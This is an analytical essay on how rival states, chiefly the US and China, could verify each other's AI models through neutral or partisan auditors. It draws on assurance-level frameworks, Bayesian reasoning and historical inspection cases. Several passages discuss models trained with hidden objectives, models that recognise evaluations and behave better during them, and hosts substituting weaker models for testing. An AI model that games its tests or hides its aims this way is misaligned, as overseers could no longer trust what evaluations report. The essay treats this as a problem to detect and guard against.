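Government testing institutes have public money and can work with secret information, but they answer to governments. The UK AI Security Institute is the most experienced outside the United States, but Britain is one of America's closest intelligence allies. The American centre, CAISI, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. Beijing will not treat an American institute's findings as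 neutral if the institute cannot be sure of its independence from the White House.

The British institute's experience also shows that public status does little to secure access. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the institute in September 2026. Later that month, Kelly (2026) cited reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would not get to test new models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The institute still had some access, since in December it published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. But companies from a friendly country could evidently choose which models to send.

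A third state such as Singapore might be a better starting point. Singapore trades heavily with China and cooperates closely with the American armed forces, so it has much to lose by offending either country. It has its own AI safety institute, and in 2025 it hosted a meeting at which American, Chinese and other researchers agreed on priorities for AI safety research. But both countries can put pressure on a small state that depends on them, and Singapore's institute has far less experience with unreleased frontier models than METR or the British institute.

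Switzerland has a much longer tradition of neutrality, but Swiss companies have not always been independent of foreign governments. For decades Crypto AG sold cipher machines from Switzerland to more than a hundred governments. In 2020 journalists revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned the company and rigged the machines so that they could read its customers' messages. A host would therefore want to know who owned, funded and staffed an auditor from Switzerland or any other third state.

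### When each side picks its own neutrals

If the two governments cannot agree on a neutral auditor, they may be tempted to let each name its own. The two sides in the Korean War tried this. Their armistice of July 1953 barred both from bringing in troops or weapons except as replacements, and created the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check. The American-led United Nations Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland. The North Korean and Chinese commanders nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia, after first proposing the Soviet Union as well.

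The armistice defined a neutral nation as one whose combat forces had not fought in Korea. Poland and Czechoslovakia met the definition, although both were in the Soviet bloc. Each side nominated two of the commission's four members, and nobody had a casting vote. When its inspection teams disagreed about a suspected violation, the Swedes and Swiss often submitted one report and the Poles and Czechoslovaks another. Swedish and Swiss members complained that their colleagues obstructed inspections in the North, and the South Korean government accused the Poles and Czechoslovaks of spying. In 1956 the United Nations Command made the teams leave the South, and the next year it announced that it would no longer observe the ban on new weapons.

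An AI testing panel of, say, British experts chosen by Washington and Russian experts chosen by Beijing could go the same way. Each government would believe its own nominees, and a disputed fault would produce two reports. It would be better to start from a long list of candidates and let each government strike out those it cannot accept, as parties to an arbitration sometimes do. Anyone left would be at least tolerable to both. But the governments might strike out everyone with enough skill, since most people who have tested frontier models have worked in the United States, Britain or China.

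### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with no national allegiance can still have a financial reason to miss faults. In the effort example above, a neutral auditor searched carefully only if a discovery was worth more than about 22 units to it. If a damning report would also lose it future audits worth 30 units, it would be better off finding nothing without a bounty, and the bounty would have to exceed about 52 units to produce the same effort.

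A large field experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, shows both how serious this problem can be and how much a change in the rules can help. Factories there hired and paid their own pollution auditors, often for less than a proper set of measurements would cost. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's regulator on a trial that covered 473 plants over two years. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made several changes together:

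- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover real measurements.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random sample of the readings.
- In the second year, they also tied auditors' pay to the accuracy of their readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from choosing better auditors.

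Two states could copy much of this by choosing auditors by lot from an agreed list and paying them from a common fund, with the same fee whatever they found. Both states would pay into the fund, so the host would have no future contracts to withhold from an auditor whose findings it disliked. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the trial cannot show whether random assignment and central payment would have been enough without the rechecks.

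The rechecks are the hardest part to copy. An engineer can return to a chimney and measure the same pollutant, but nobody has a correct answer to check a clean report on an AI model against. One substitute is to have a second team attack a random sample of the models that passed, and another is to give auditors a model with a planted fault and see whether they find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a similar test, in which four teams investigated a model trained to pursue a hidden aim. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the aim, and the team with only black-box access did not. A test like this measures skill as well as honesty, and auditors who knew that some assignments contained planted faults would have a reason to keep looking.

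*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends similar protections for audits of AI companies. Lead auditors should hold no shares in the company, payment should never depend on the result, and audit firms should avoid relying heavily on any one client. In other industries, regulators commonly become concerned when a single client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. AI auditors may struggle to stay below such a limit because so few companies build frontier models.

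### Four levels of assurance

Even a perfectly independent auditor can only report on what it sees. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Access | Duration | Estimated cost | Independence rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Standard disclosure of conflicts of interest |
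| AAL-2, moderate | Some access to internals; safety documents, samples of logs, staff interviews | At least several months | $1 million or more | Cooling-off periods between jobs, varied sources of income, published terms |
| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Payment from someone other than the audited company; an oversight body that can inspect the audit |
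| AAL-4, very high | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Several independently selected teams; probably government involvement |

The levels differ most in what the auditor must take on trust. At AAL-1, auditors accept most of the company's statements. A sound AAL-1 conclusion might be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, auditors gather their own evidence and check that the model they examined is the one in use, but they still assume the company is not actively deceiving them. They can catch carelessness and selective reporting but could miss a second version of the model that the company never mentioned.

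AAL-3 auditors should detect most concealment, but they would still have to assume that their monitoring equipment works as intended and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues warn that AAL-3 could fail against compromised monitoring, tampered hardware or several parties acting together. A company would find such a deception difficult to arrange, but a state could order its chip suppliers, data centres and laboratories to cooperate. A distrustful rival would therefore expect the kinds of deception that AAL-3 could miss.

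Only AAL-4 is designed for a well-funded opponent who will take every chance to cheat. Auditors would verify the computing hardware itself and destroy samples of it to look for tampering. Separate teams would check the same facts without relying on each other's tools, and whistleblowers could collect rewards for revealing hidden computing power or stolen models. The teams would attack the verification system as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues call this level "treaty-grade" and mention agreements between the United States and China as a possible use.

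In January 2026, they judged AAL-4 infeasible. They thought it might be ready by late 2027 if large investments began soon, and AAL-3 by early 2027. They expected AAL-2 to become practical during 2026. Transluce's six-week pilot looks closest to AAL-1, with some of the internal documents that belong to AAL-2. METR's work at Anthropic goes further, since it includes interviews and internal data, but it is still far from a system that could expose a state determined to deceive.

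These limits would apply to a rival's experts as well. AAL-4 is also hard to reconcile with neutrality, because its auditors may need security clearances that the host government could refuse to grant. The host would then have a veto over the auditors, much as OpenAI has over Transluce's team.

### Hiring an international inspectorate

A new international body could, in principle, meet all three tests. Its staff would answer to the organisation, member states would fund it jointly, and its founding treaty could guarantee that both governments received its reports. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari argue for a new inspectorate modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), rather than giving the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) extra duties. The new body's inspectors would still be citizens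 of particular states, and states have used international inspectors for espionage before, so joint funding alone would not guarantee the inspectors' loyalty to the organisation.

Recruitment may be a bigger obstacle. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An engineer at the bottom of that range would take a pay cut of nearly three-quarters to join at the top of the inspectors' scale. AI companies would also want to hire almost anyone good enough to inspect them, whereas fewer private employers compete for chemical weapons inspectors.

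The OPCW also limits its inspectors to seven years of service, a rule that Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. If an AI inspectorate combined this limit with the cooling-off periods that protect an auditor's independence, an engineer might have to leave after seven years and then wait before taking a job with any company the inspectorate had inspected. Few people with offers from those companies would accept such terms unless the pay made up for them or they cared a great deal about the work.

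A hundred testers at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, which is about as much as the OPCW's annual budget but far less than leading AI developers spend on computing. Persuading member states to pay AI inspectors ten times as much as nuclear inspectors may be harder than raising the money. The estimate of several million dollars a year for an AAL-4 audit also looks low, since it would cover only a handful of people at industry salaries.

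An inspectorate could save money by keeping a small permanent staff and hiring specialists for each test. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of AI companies could do narrow technical tasks under an independent lead auditor, because strict conflict-of-interest rules might otherwise exclude too many qualified people. For models already on sale, the inspectorate could also run prize contests like Gray Swan's. It could not use such contests for a host's unreleased models, so it would need testers it could trust with the secrets and afford to keep.

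## Whose report should a distrustful government believe?

An auditor can be independent of both rival states and still fail to convince either. Washington may respect a Swiss auditor's record but suspect that Beijing has compromised it. A country such as Brazil, deciding whether to use a Chinese model, may have similar doubts about American testers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability from new evidence, shows how much such suspicions should reduce the weight a government gives a report. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones.

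### A clean report from one's own team or from a neutral

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 Chinese models, 300 have a disqualifying fault. Washington's own experts, whom it trusts completely, detect 60% of the faulty models. They clear the 700 sound models and miss 120 faulty ones, so a clean report lowers the chance that a model is faulty from 30% to 120/820, or 14.6%.

A neutral auditor detects half of the faulty models it tests honestly, and Washington thinks there is a 20% chance that China has captured the auditor, in which case it will clear every model. Out of 300 faulty models, the auditor would on average clear 60 because of capture and miss 120 of the other 240 in honest testing. These 180 faulty models get clean reports along with the 700 sound ones, so a model with a clean report has a 180/880, or 20.5%, chance of being faulty.

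If *c* is the chance that the neutral auditor has been captured and *d* is its detection rate when honest, its effective detection rate is (1 − *c*)*d*. To be as reassuring as Washington's own team, it needs 0.8*d* = 0.6, so *d* must be 0.75. Deeper access could make that rate possible, since China might let a neutral auditor examine a model's weights while allowing American experts only to send prompts. In the experiment with a planted hidden aim described above, only the black-box team failed. If white-box access raised the neutral auditor's detection rate to 0.9, its clean report would leave a 10.7% chance of a fault, and Washington should prefer that report to one from its own team.

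An auditor's skill cannot make up for every level of distrust. If Washington puts the chance that China has captured a neutral auditor above 40%, even one that never misses a fault is less reassuring than the American team. At 20%, a perfect neutral auditor still leaves a 7.9% chance of a fault, and more testing by the same auditor will not lower it. Washington would do better to hire a second auditor that China would have to capture separately.

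The relevant risk is also the chance that the host captures the auditor when the model is faulty, since a host with a sound model has little reason to bribe or threaten anyone. An auditor might do honest work on nine sound models and give way on a faulty tenth, so a good record is less reassuring than it looks.

*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) suggests that consulting both can be worse than consulting one. It models a leader who can hear from a loyal adviser, who shares the leader's aims but knows less, from a better-informed but more biased adviser, or from both. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may do better to drop the loyal adviser, because this keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader replaces the informed adviser instead.

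### What other countries make of an accusation

Brazil has only Washington's word for what American testers found. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 models are faulty, that the testers catch 180 of them, and that Washington invents a fault 30% of the time when its testers find nothing. Washington would then accuse the 180 models its testers caught, 36 of the 120 faulty models they missed, and 210 of the 700 sound ones. Of these 426 accusations, 216 would concern faulty models, so an accusation should raise Brazil's estimate of the chance that a model is faulty only from 30% to 51%.

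Suppose a neutral auditor accuses a faulty model with probability 0.4 and a sound one, by mistake, with probability 0.02. It makes 120 correct accusations and 14 mistaken ones, so when it accuses a model, Brazil should raise its estimate that the model is faulty to 90%. The neutral auditor finds fewer faults than the Americans, but Brazil learns far more from each fault the auditor reports.

Washington's invented faults don't make its clean reports less reliable. It invents a fault for 30% of the faulty models whose faults its testers missed and for 30% of the sound ones, so clean reports fall by the same proportion in both groups. That leaves 84 faulty models among the 574 with clean reports, which is again 14.6%. Brazil can therefore dismiss most American accusations and still take an American clean report seriously.

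A rival may also hide a fault so that it can use it later. If Washington invents no faults but hides 30% of those its testers find, it clears 54 models it knows to be faulty, as well as the 120 faulty models its testers missed. A model that it publicly reports as clean then has a 174/874, or 19.9%, chance of being faulty, nearly as high as with the neutral auditor that China may have captured.

| Tester | Chance of a fault after a clean report | Chance of a fault after an accusation |
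|---|---|---|
| Rival that reports honestly | 14.6% | 100% |
| Rival that invents a fault 30% of the time when it finds none | 14.6% | 51% |
| Rival that hides 30% of its finds | 19.9% | 100% |
| Rival that does both | 22.0% | 44% |
| Neutral that accuses 40% of faulty models and 2% of sound ones | 20.8% | 90% |

If a rival hides some faults, inventing others makes its clean reports less reliable, because it clears fewer sound models and faulty ones make up a larger share of those it clears. Brazil cannot observe whether Washington hides or invents faults, so it has to judge from Washington's past conduct and from what Washington would gain in this case.

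### Why a biased tester can be more useful

Partisan testers can slant a report without lying. American testers, for example, might report a fault where others would see a borderline result. Suppose a test gives strong signs of a fault in 40% of faulty models, weak signs in 30% and none in the rest. Among sound models, the figures are 2%, 28% and 70%. A neutral tester reports a fault only when the signs are strong, while the Americans also report one when the signs are weak.

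Brazil then puts the chance of a fault at 50% after an American accusation and at 90% after one from the neutral auditor. But a clean report is more reassuring when it comes from the Americans. It leaves a 15.5% chance of a fault, because testers who were eager to object found nothing. The neutral auditor's clean report leaves a 20.8% chance, because that auditor also clears models with weak signs of a fault.

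Which report is more useful depends on what Brazil would do without either. If it will use the model only when the chance of a fault is below 18%, only the American clean report can change its mind. If it will use the model unless the chance exceeds 60%, only the neutral's accusation would stop it. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, argues similarly that a rational decision-maker may do best to consult political advisers who share the decision-maker's leaning, without assuming that biased advice is cheaper or valuable in itself. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies the idea to foreign policy and argues that a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation can alert a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral's advice cannot.

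A Chinese developer with a sound model has something to gain from American testers that neutral testers could not provide. It could tell a wary buyer that even the Americans found nothing, which would be a strong argument. But the argument depends on the buyer knowing which result the testers would prefer. If Brazil suspects that American intelligence wants foreign ministries to adopt the model because it has a secret way into it, Brazil can no longer assume that a clean report from American testers goes against American interests.

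### Why a peacemaker may not be believed

Neutral auditors may have a further problem, one that Kydd (2002) identified for mediators in *Which Side Are You On?*. Suppose one state holds something that another wants, and must decide how much to concede without knowing whether the other will fight. A mediator has some information about this. If the mediator warns that the other side will fight, the first state concedes more and war becomes less likely. Reporting that the other side is bluffing has the opposite effect. A mediator who cares only about peace will therefore give the warning regardless of the information, and the first state, knowing this, will ignore it.

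The first state will believe a mediator who is somewhat on its side. Such a mediator would tell it to stand firm if the other side were bluffing, so a warning from that mediator is credible. But a mediator so biased that it cares more about the prize than the state does will urge the state to stand firm even if the other side is not bluffing.

Kydd compares two attempts at mediation. In 1982 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, tried to convince Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Haig was telling the truth, but the United States favored Britain, and General Galtieri replied that the British would not fight. In June 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded Slobodan Milosevic to accept a settlement over Kosovo, after Russia had warned that NATO was preparing a ground invasion. Milosevic could believe the warning because Russia was on Serbia's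 side. Two cases cannot prove the theory, and NATO had also been bombing Serbia for more than two months when Milosevic accepted.

A clean report on an AI model is reassuring, so an auditor that wants above all to preserve an agreement between Washington and Beijing has a reason to clear a model it has doubts about. Even if no one bribes the auditor, the effect on Washington's estimate is the same as if China had captured it. The staff of a treaty organisation are especially open to this suspicion because their jobs depend on the treaty. Washington might more readily believe a British tester, whose country would also suffer from a missed fault.

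The argument does not apply to all neutrals. In the theory that Kydd draws on, someone who is wholly indifferent to the outcome can be believed, like a stranger who tells you the time. A technical firm on a fixed fee, with plenty of other work, is closer to indifferent than a diplomat is. A mediator can also only make assertions, whereas a red-teamer can usually demonstrate a fault, so the problem is mostly with reports that find no faults.

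Kydd's model may also explain why a host might admit testers biased against it. If everyone takes a refusal as a sign that the host has something to hide, even a host with a faulty AI model may prefer to let the testers in and hope they miss the fault. But a host can plausibly refuse in order to protect its secrets, which makes a refusal weaker evidence of a fault. If 80% of hosts with faulty models and 50% of those with sound ones would refuse, a refusal should raise the rival's estimated probability of a fault only from 30% to about 41%.

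### Iraq: a clean report against a strong suspicion

In 2003 the United States had to decide whether to believe neutral inspectors about Iraq's weapons. The UN Security Council had ordered Iraq to readmit the inspectors in November 2002. A UN commission under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles, while the IAEA under Mohamed ElBaradei looked for a nuclear weapons programme. Blix's teams carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months. They found missiles that exceeded the permitted range and oversaw the destruction of dozens of them, but found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

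On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that the IAEA had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. Blix was more guarded because Iraq had not accounted for all its old stocks, and he said the remaining work would take months. Nine days later Vice President Dick Cheney said on television that ElBaradei was wrong and that the IAEA had underestimated Iraq before. Cheney was right about the past, because the agency had missed a large secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War. The United States and its allies invaded within days.

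A clean report has little effect on a government that is already nearly certain of a violation. Suppose Washington was 95% sure that Iraq had banned weapons and thought the inspectors had a 60% chance of detecting them. When the inspectors found nothing, its confidence should have fallen only to 88%. Had it put their chance of detection at 90%, its confidence should still have been 66%. On those figures, even completely neutral inspectors could not have changed Washington's mind.

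But the inspectors' results should also have made Washington doubt the intelligence behind its 95%, because they had found no banned weapons at sites that Western agencies had told them about. A rival that gives a neutral auditor tips about a model should likewise doubt its own intelligence if the auditor follows up the tips and finds nothing.

After the invasion the United States sent its own team, the Iraq Survey Group, with more than a thousand staff. In October 2004 it reported that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991 and had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme. President George W. Bush accepted that Iraq had not had the weapons, and the UN inspectors turned out to have been largely right. Few people doubted the American team, because its findings embarrassed the government that had sent it. But the team also had the access of an occupying army, so we cannot tell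 how much of its credibility came from its nationality and how much from that access.

### When the accused state demands a seat

A government that accuses another has to persuade other countries, and neutral experts have helped only partly with that. On 4 March 2018, somebody used a nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Britain blamed Russia and asked the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to check its identification of the poison. Russia called a special meeting of the OPCW's Executive Council for 4 April and proposed a joint British-Russian inquiry.

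Kalamanov and Rybalchenko (2018), in *Statement by G.V. Kalamanov*, told the council that Russia would recognise an investigation's findings only if Russians took part. As a compromise, they proposed a multilateral team to which Britain could invite the countries it wanted and Russia could add some of its partners. Foggo (2018), in *Statement to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, replied for Britain that investigating jointly with the likely perpetrator would be "perverse". Britain relied instead on the independent laboratories that the OPCW had designated to analyse the samples.

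Russia lost the vote by 6 to 15, with 17 abstentions, according to the UK government's *Foreign Secretary Boris Johnson responds to defeat of Russia's proposals at OPCW*. China and Iran were among the countries that supported the proposal, The Moscow Times (2018) reported. Russia took the abstentions as a sign that many countries doubted Britain's accusation, according to the Associated Press (2018). The abstentions are poor evidence of that, since the vote concerned procedure and a country could abstain merely to avoid offending either side. But they do show that most of the council was unwilling to vote with Britain, even on whether to let the chief suspect join the inquiry.

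The OPCW then confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, but its report did not say who had made it. *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin* (2018) emphasized this omission. Shulgin also complained that the OPCW had given its detailed chemical analysis only to London, and said Russia would accept no conclusions until Russian experts saw that analysis, the victims and all of Britain's information.

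The complaint about the analysis had some force, because a neutral body that shows its work to only one side gives the other an easy reason to doubt it. But full participation probably would not have satisfied Russia. Foggo recalled that Russia had joined the rest of the Security Council to create a body to investigate chemical attacks in Syria, then closed that body down after it blamed the Syrian government for an attack at Khan Sheikhoun.

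South Korea had faced a similar demand eight years earlier. On 26 March 2010 its warship *Cheonan* sank near the sea border with North Korea, and 46 sailors died. The Joint Civilian-Military Investigation Group's *Investigation Result on the Sinking of ROKS “Cheonan”* (2010) lists 50 South Korean experts and 24 foreigners, from the United States, Australia, Britain and Sweden. The group concluded that a North Korean torpedo had sunk the ship. Its best evidence was a propeller and motor that a dredging ship had recovered nearby, which matched drawings in a North Korean export brochure.

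Sweden was the only one of the four foreign countries outside an alliance with the United States, and its team leader signed the final report, according to Daily NK's *Final Report on Cheonan Sinking Released*. But a separate intelligence task force found that small submarines had left a North Korean base two or three days before the attack. The Joint Civilian-Military Investigation Group lists the United States, Australia, Canada and Britain among that task force's five members, but not Sweden. So the Swedes could vouch for the wreckage, but apparently not for some of the secret evidence about who fired the torpedo. The OPCW's report on Salisbury had the same limitation. A neutral auditor of AI models could face it too, if a rival pointed to a fault that anyone could see but relied on secret intelligence to claim that the host had planted it.

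North Korea called the findings a fabrication and demanded that South Korea admit its own inspectors. Its ambassador argued that Seoul had no reason to refuse if it had nothing to hide, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference on Situation in Korean Peninsula* (2010). He also reminded the Security Council of what the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, had told it about Iraq in February 2003. North Korea could therefore cite an earlier false accusation as a reason to doubt this one. Sin (2010) repeated the demand for an inspection in *Letter dated 6 July 2010 from the Permanent Representative*. Seoul rejected the demand, and the Security Council condemned the sinking without directly blaming North Korea, Fox News reported.

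South Korea probably lost little evidence by keeping North Korea's inspectors out. North Korea would have denied the attack whether or not it was guilty, so a bare denial from its inspectors would not have been evidence either way. Specific objections could have been more useful, because others could have checked them. Russia sent naval experts to Seoul for a week, and *Hankyoreh special* (2010) quotes a document in which they apparently judged that a mine was a likelier cause than a torpedo and that the torpedo parts looked as if they had been underwater for at least six months. But *Seoul denies report on Russias Cheonan assessment* (Kang, 2010) cites a South Korean official who said Russia had reached no clear conclusion. The unconfirmed leak added to the doubts but did not give anyone a second report to examine.

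The foreign experts did not convince everyone in South Korea either. *Rethinking the Prospects for Korean Democracy* (Suh and Nam, 2013) cites a 2011 survey in which two-thirds of South Koreans did not believe the torpedo finding. Suh and Nam also reject the finding, objecting that the defence ministry led an inquiry into its own ship and that the foreign experts were all soldiers or officials. The Korea Times (2010) reported that in a small survey of Chinese people by a South Korean lawmaker's staff, 11% blamed North Korea for the sinking and 22% blamed South Korea. Adding a few neutral members to a team that the accuser ran evidently did not persuade most people that the team was neutral.

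An accusation about an AI model should be easier to settle than either of these, because American testers can repeat an attack on a Chinese model while Chinese and Brazilian experts watch. Nobody can repeat the sinking of the *Cheonan*. If having to demonstrate a fault cut the chance of successfully inventing one from 30% to 3%, an American accusation would raise Brazil's estimate to 90%, the same as a neutral's would. The experts might still disagree about how dangerous the demonstrated behaviour was. They would also need a copy of the model that the host could not alter between the discovery and the demonstration.

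### When the test itself misleads

The calculations so far assume that testers examine the real model and that it behaves normally. But a host could give either tester a less dangerous substitute. Black-box testers are easy to fool because the host can send their prompts to one model and its own users' prompts to another. White-box testers can closely examine the weights they are given and still not know whether anyone uses them.

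In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest running the model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and keeps its contents hidden. The chip can compute a fingerprint of the weights, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters a single number in them. If the fingerprint in the test matches the one on the computers that serve users, the testers had the right weights. The *Summary* of that work by MIRI, a Californian nonprofit that researches AI risk, notes that such a check could catch a host slipping a weaker model into the test, but that existing chips may not withstand tampering by a well-funded state.

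Matching fingerprints show only that the tested model runs on the computers someone checked, and a host could run a different model elsewhere. Even a model with identical weights can behave differently with other instructions, tools or safety filters. Developers also update their models often, so a match soon goes out of date.

Even when testers have the right model, it can mislead them by recognising a test and behaving better than usual. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars did this, using software that detected an official emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A host could train a model to do something similar, for instance by teaching it to recognise the phrases and puzzles that testers favour. A model might also learn this behaviour in training without anybody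 intending it. The written reasoning of leading models already sometimes includes remarks that they seem to be in a test.

Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose Volkswagen by driving its cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. Testers of a released model can do much the same by opening ordinary customer accounts and setting it realistic tasks. For an unreleased model, they could replay tasks that the developer's staff had given it and compare the results with the original records. White-box testers can also look for internal activity that occurs when the model recognizes a test, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse. Testers with only black-box access cannot do this, so a neutral auditor with deeper access than the rival would have a further advantage. Even so, nobody can be sure of removing every clue that the model is being tested. MIRI judges that,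 as of 2026, AI abilities are still growing faster than evaluators' means of testing them.

A deception that works equally well on both testers lowers their detection rates by the same proportion, so the neutral still needs 0.75 to match the Americans. But it makes agreement between them less reassuring. Suppose Washington has clean reports from its own team and from a neutral with a 20% chance of capture. If their misses are independent, the chance of a fault falls to about 9%. If a host with a faulty model has a 30% chance of fooling both testers with a substitute, the chance of a fault falls only to about 17%. In that case, Washington would gain more from a different kind of check than from a third team attacking the same copy. It could compare fingerprints, for example, or test the model through customer accounts.

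## Which tester is likelier to leak the host's secrets?

A neutral auditor with white-box access could do more to reassure Washington about a Chinese model than American experts who can only send prompts. But the auditor would also see more of what China wants to keep secret. China would therefore have to consider how much each tester would see and how likely that information is to reach the American government.

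### What a tester can carry away

Every tester sees the model's outputs, which another developer could use for distillation, and that developer may not need many. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used those to further train an Alibaba model. Contestants in one of the red-teaming contests described above made more attempts than that on a single model. Most answers to a red team would be refusals or replies to odd requests, which make poor training material, but a tester could slip in some ordinary hard problems. Some testers can also read the model's written reasoning, which is more useful for distillation than its answers alone. Any company that trains models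 could use this material, including one from a friendly country.

Testers also learn how the safeguards work and where they fail. A careless tester could do harm without any foreign government's involvement by leaking a method for making a model help with a pathogen, which a terrorist or criminal could then use. But this knowledge goes out of date once the host learns of the fault and fixes it.

The model's true level of capability matters mainly to a hostile state. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, notes that inspection could expose a state that is bluffing about its power. A host might be just as reluctant to reveal that its model is better than the rival thought, since the rival might then speed up its own work. Even a perfectly discreet neutral auditor cannot keep all of this secret, because the rival receives its report. If the report states that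 a Chinese model cannot help design a nuclear weapon, the United States learns something about the limits of Chinese AI.

White-box testers can also learn about the model's internals and its developers' methods. Stolen weights would be dangerous even in the hands of a criminal gang, because anyone with enough computing equipment could run them. The host can guard against theft by keeping the weights on its own machines and searching visitors for storage devices. A good training method, however, may be short enough for a tester to memorise. Only the few organisations that train frontier models could make much use of such a method, but some of them are in the rival state.

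### Comparing expected losses

A host can compare testers by their expected loss, *E* = *q* × *V*, where *q* is the chance that what a tester sees reaches the rival state and *V* is what it would be worth to the rival beyond what spying already yields. For American testers of a Chinese model, *q* is 1 because they answer to the American government. For illustration, suppose that black-box access to the model is worth 10 units to Washington, that white-box access is worth 60, and that what a neutral tester sees has a 10% chance of reaching Washington.

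| Tester | Access | *q* | *V* | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | Black-box | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Rival | White-box | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Neutral | Black-box | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Neutral | White-box | 0.1 | 60 | 6 |

With the same access, the neutral is safer for China unless it is certain to leak. But China would probably have to give a neutral deeper access to make its clean report as reassuring as one from American experts. China would lose 6 units on average by giving a neutral white-box access and 10 by giving an American team black-box access, so the neutral is still safer, provided its probability of leaking, *q*, is below 10/60, or one sixth.

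A team can exceed that limit even if no member is especially unreliable. If each member sees everything and has a 2% chance of passing it to Washington, independently of the others, a team of six has an 11% chance of leaking. A team of ten has an 18% chance, which is too high. An international inspectorate with a hundred employees could not let all of them see everything.

Comparing averages may also mislead a cautious government. China might prefer a certain loss of 10 units, which it can prepare for, to a one-in-ten chance of losing 60 without knowing it. *E* also counts only what reaches the rival state, although weights and jailbreaks could do harm if others obtained them.

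*V* depends on how much the rival already knows. *Verification for International AI Governance* points out that an inspection gives away no new secrets if the rival's intelligence agencies have already learned everything it would reveal by accident. But the host will seldom know how much its rival has stolen, and the rival has good reason not to say.

### How American spies used UN inspectors in Iraq

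The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was formally neutral. The Security Council created it in 1991 to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Its leaders were Rolf Ekeus, a Swede, and then Richard Butler, an Australian. But it relied on governments for much of its equipment and many of its experts, including the United States, which had just fought a war against Iraq.

UNSCOM's cameras eventually watched more than 300 Iraqi sites. At first inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad through radio relay stations. Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N*, reported that the American technicians who installed and maintained the system were intelligence operatives, and that they hid antennas in the relays to pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. These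 messages helped American military planners but generally had nothing to do with banned weapons.

Washington did not tell Ekeus or Butler, but Gellman's sources said the CIA told their American deputy, Charles Duelfer, so that UNSCOM's headquarters staff would not get in the way. Some UNSCOM technicians noticed unexplained bursts of radio signals but could not trace them. US officials said they had considered the risk of discrediting international inspection but went ahead because so much was at stake in Iraq and discovery seemed unlikely. One added that they did not want their access to Iraqi communications to depend on a multinational body.

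Gellman relied on anonymous officials and classified documents. Ekeus doubted the story, saying that Iraqi technicians were always taking the relays apart and should have found any hidden antennas. But spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the State Department and the White House would not repeat the government's earlier categorical denials. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* quotes a White House spokesman who said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM but refused to comment on whether UNSCOM had known.

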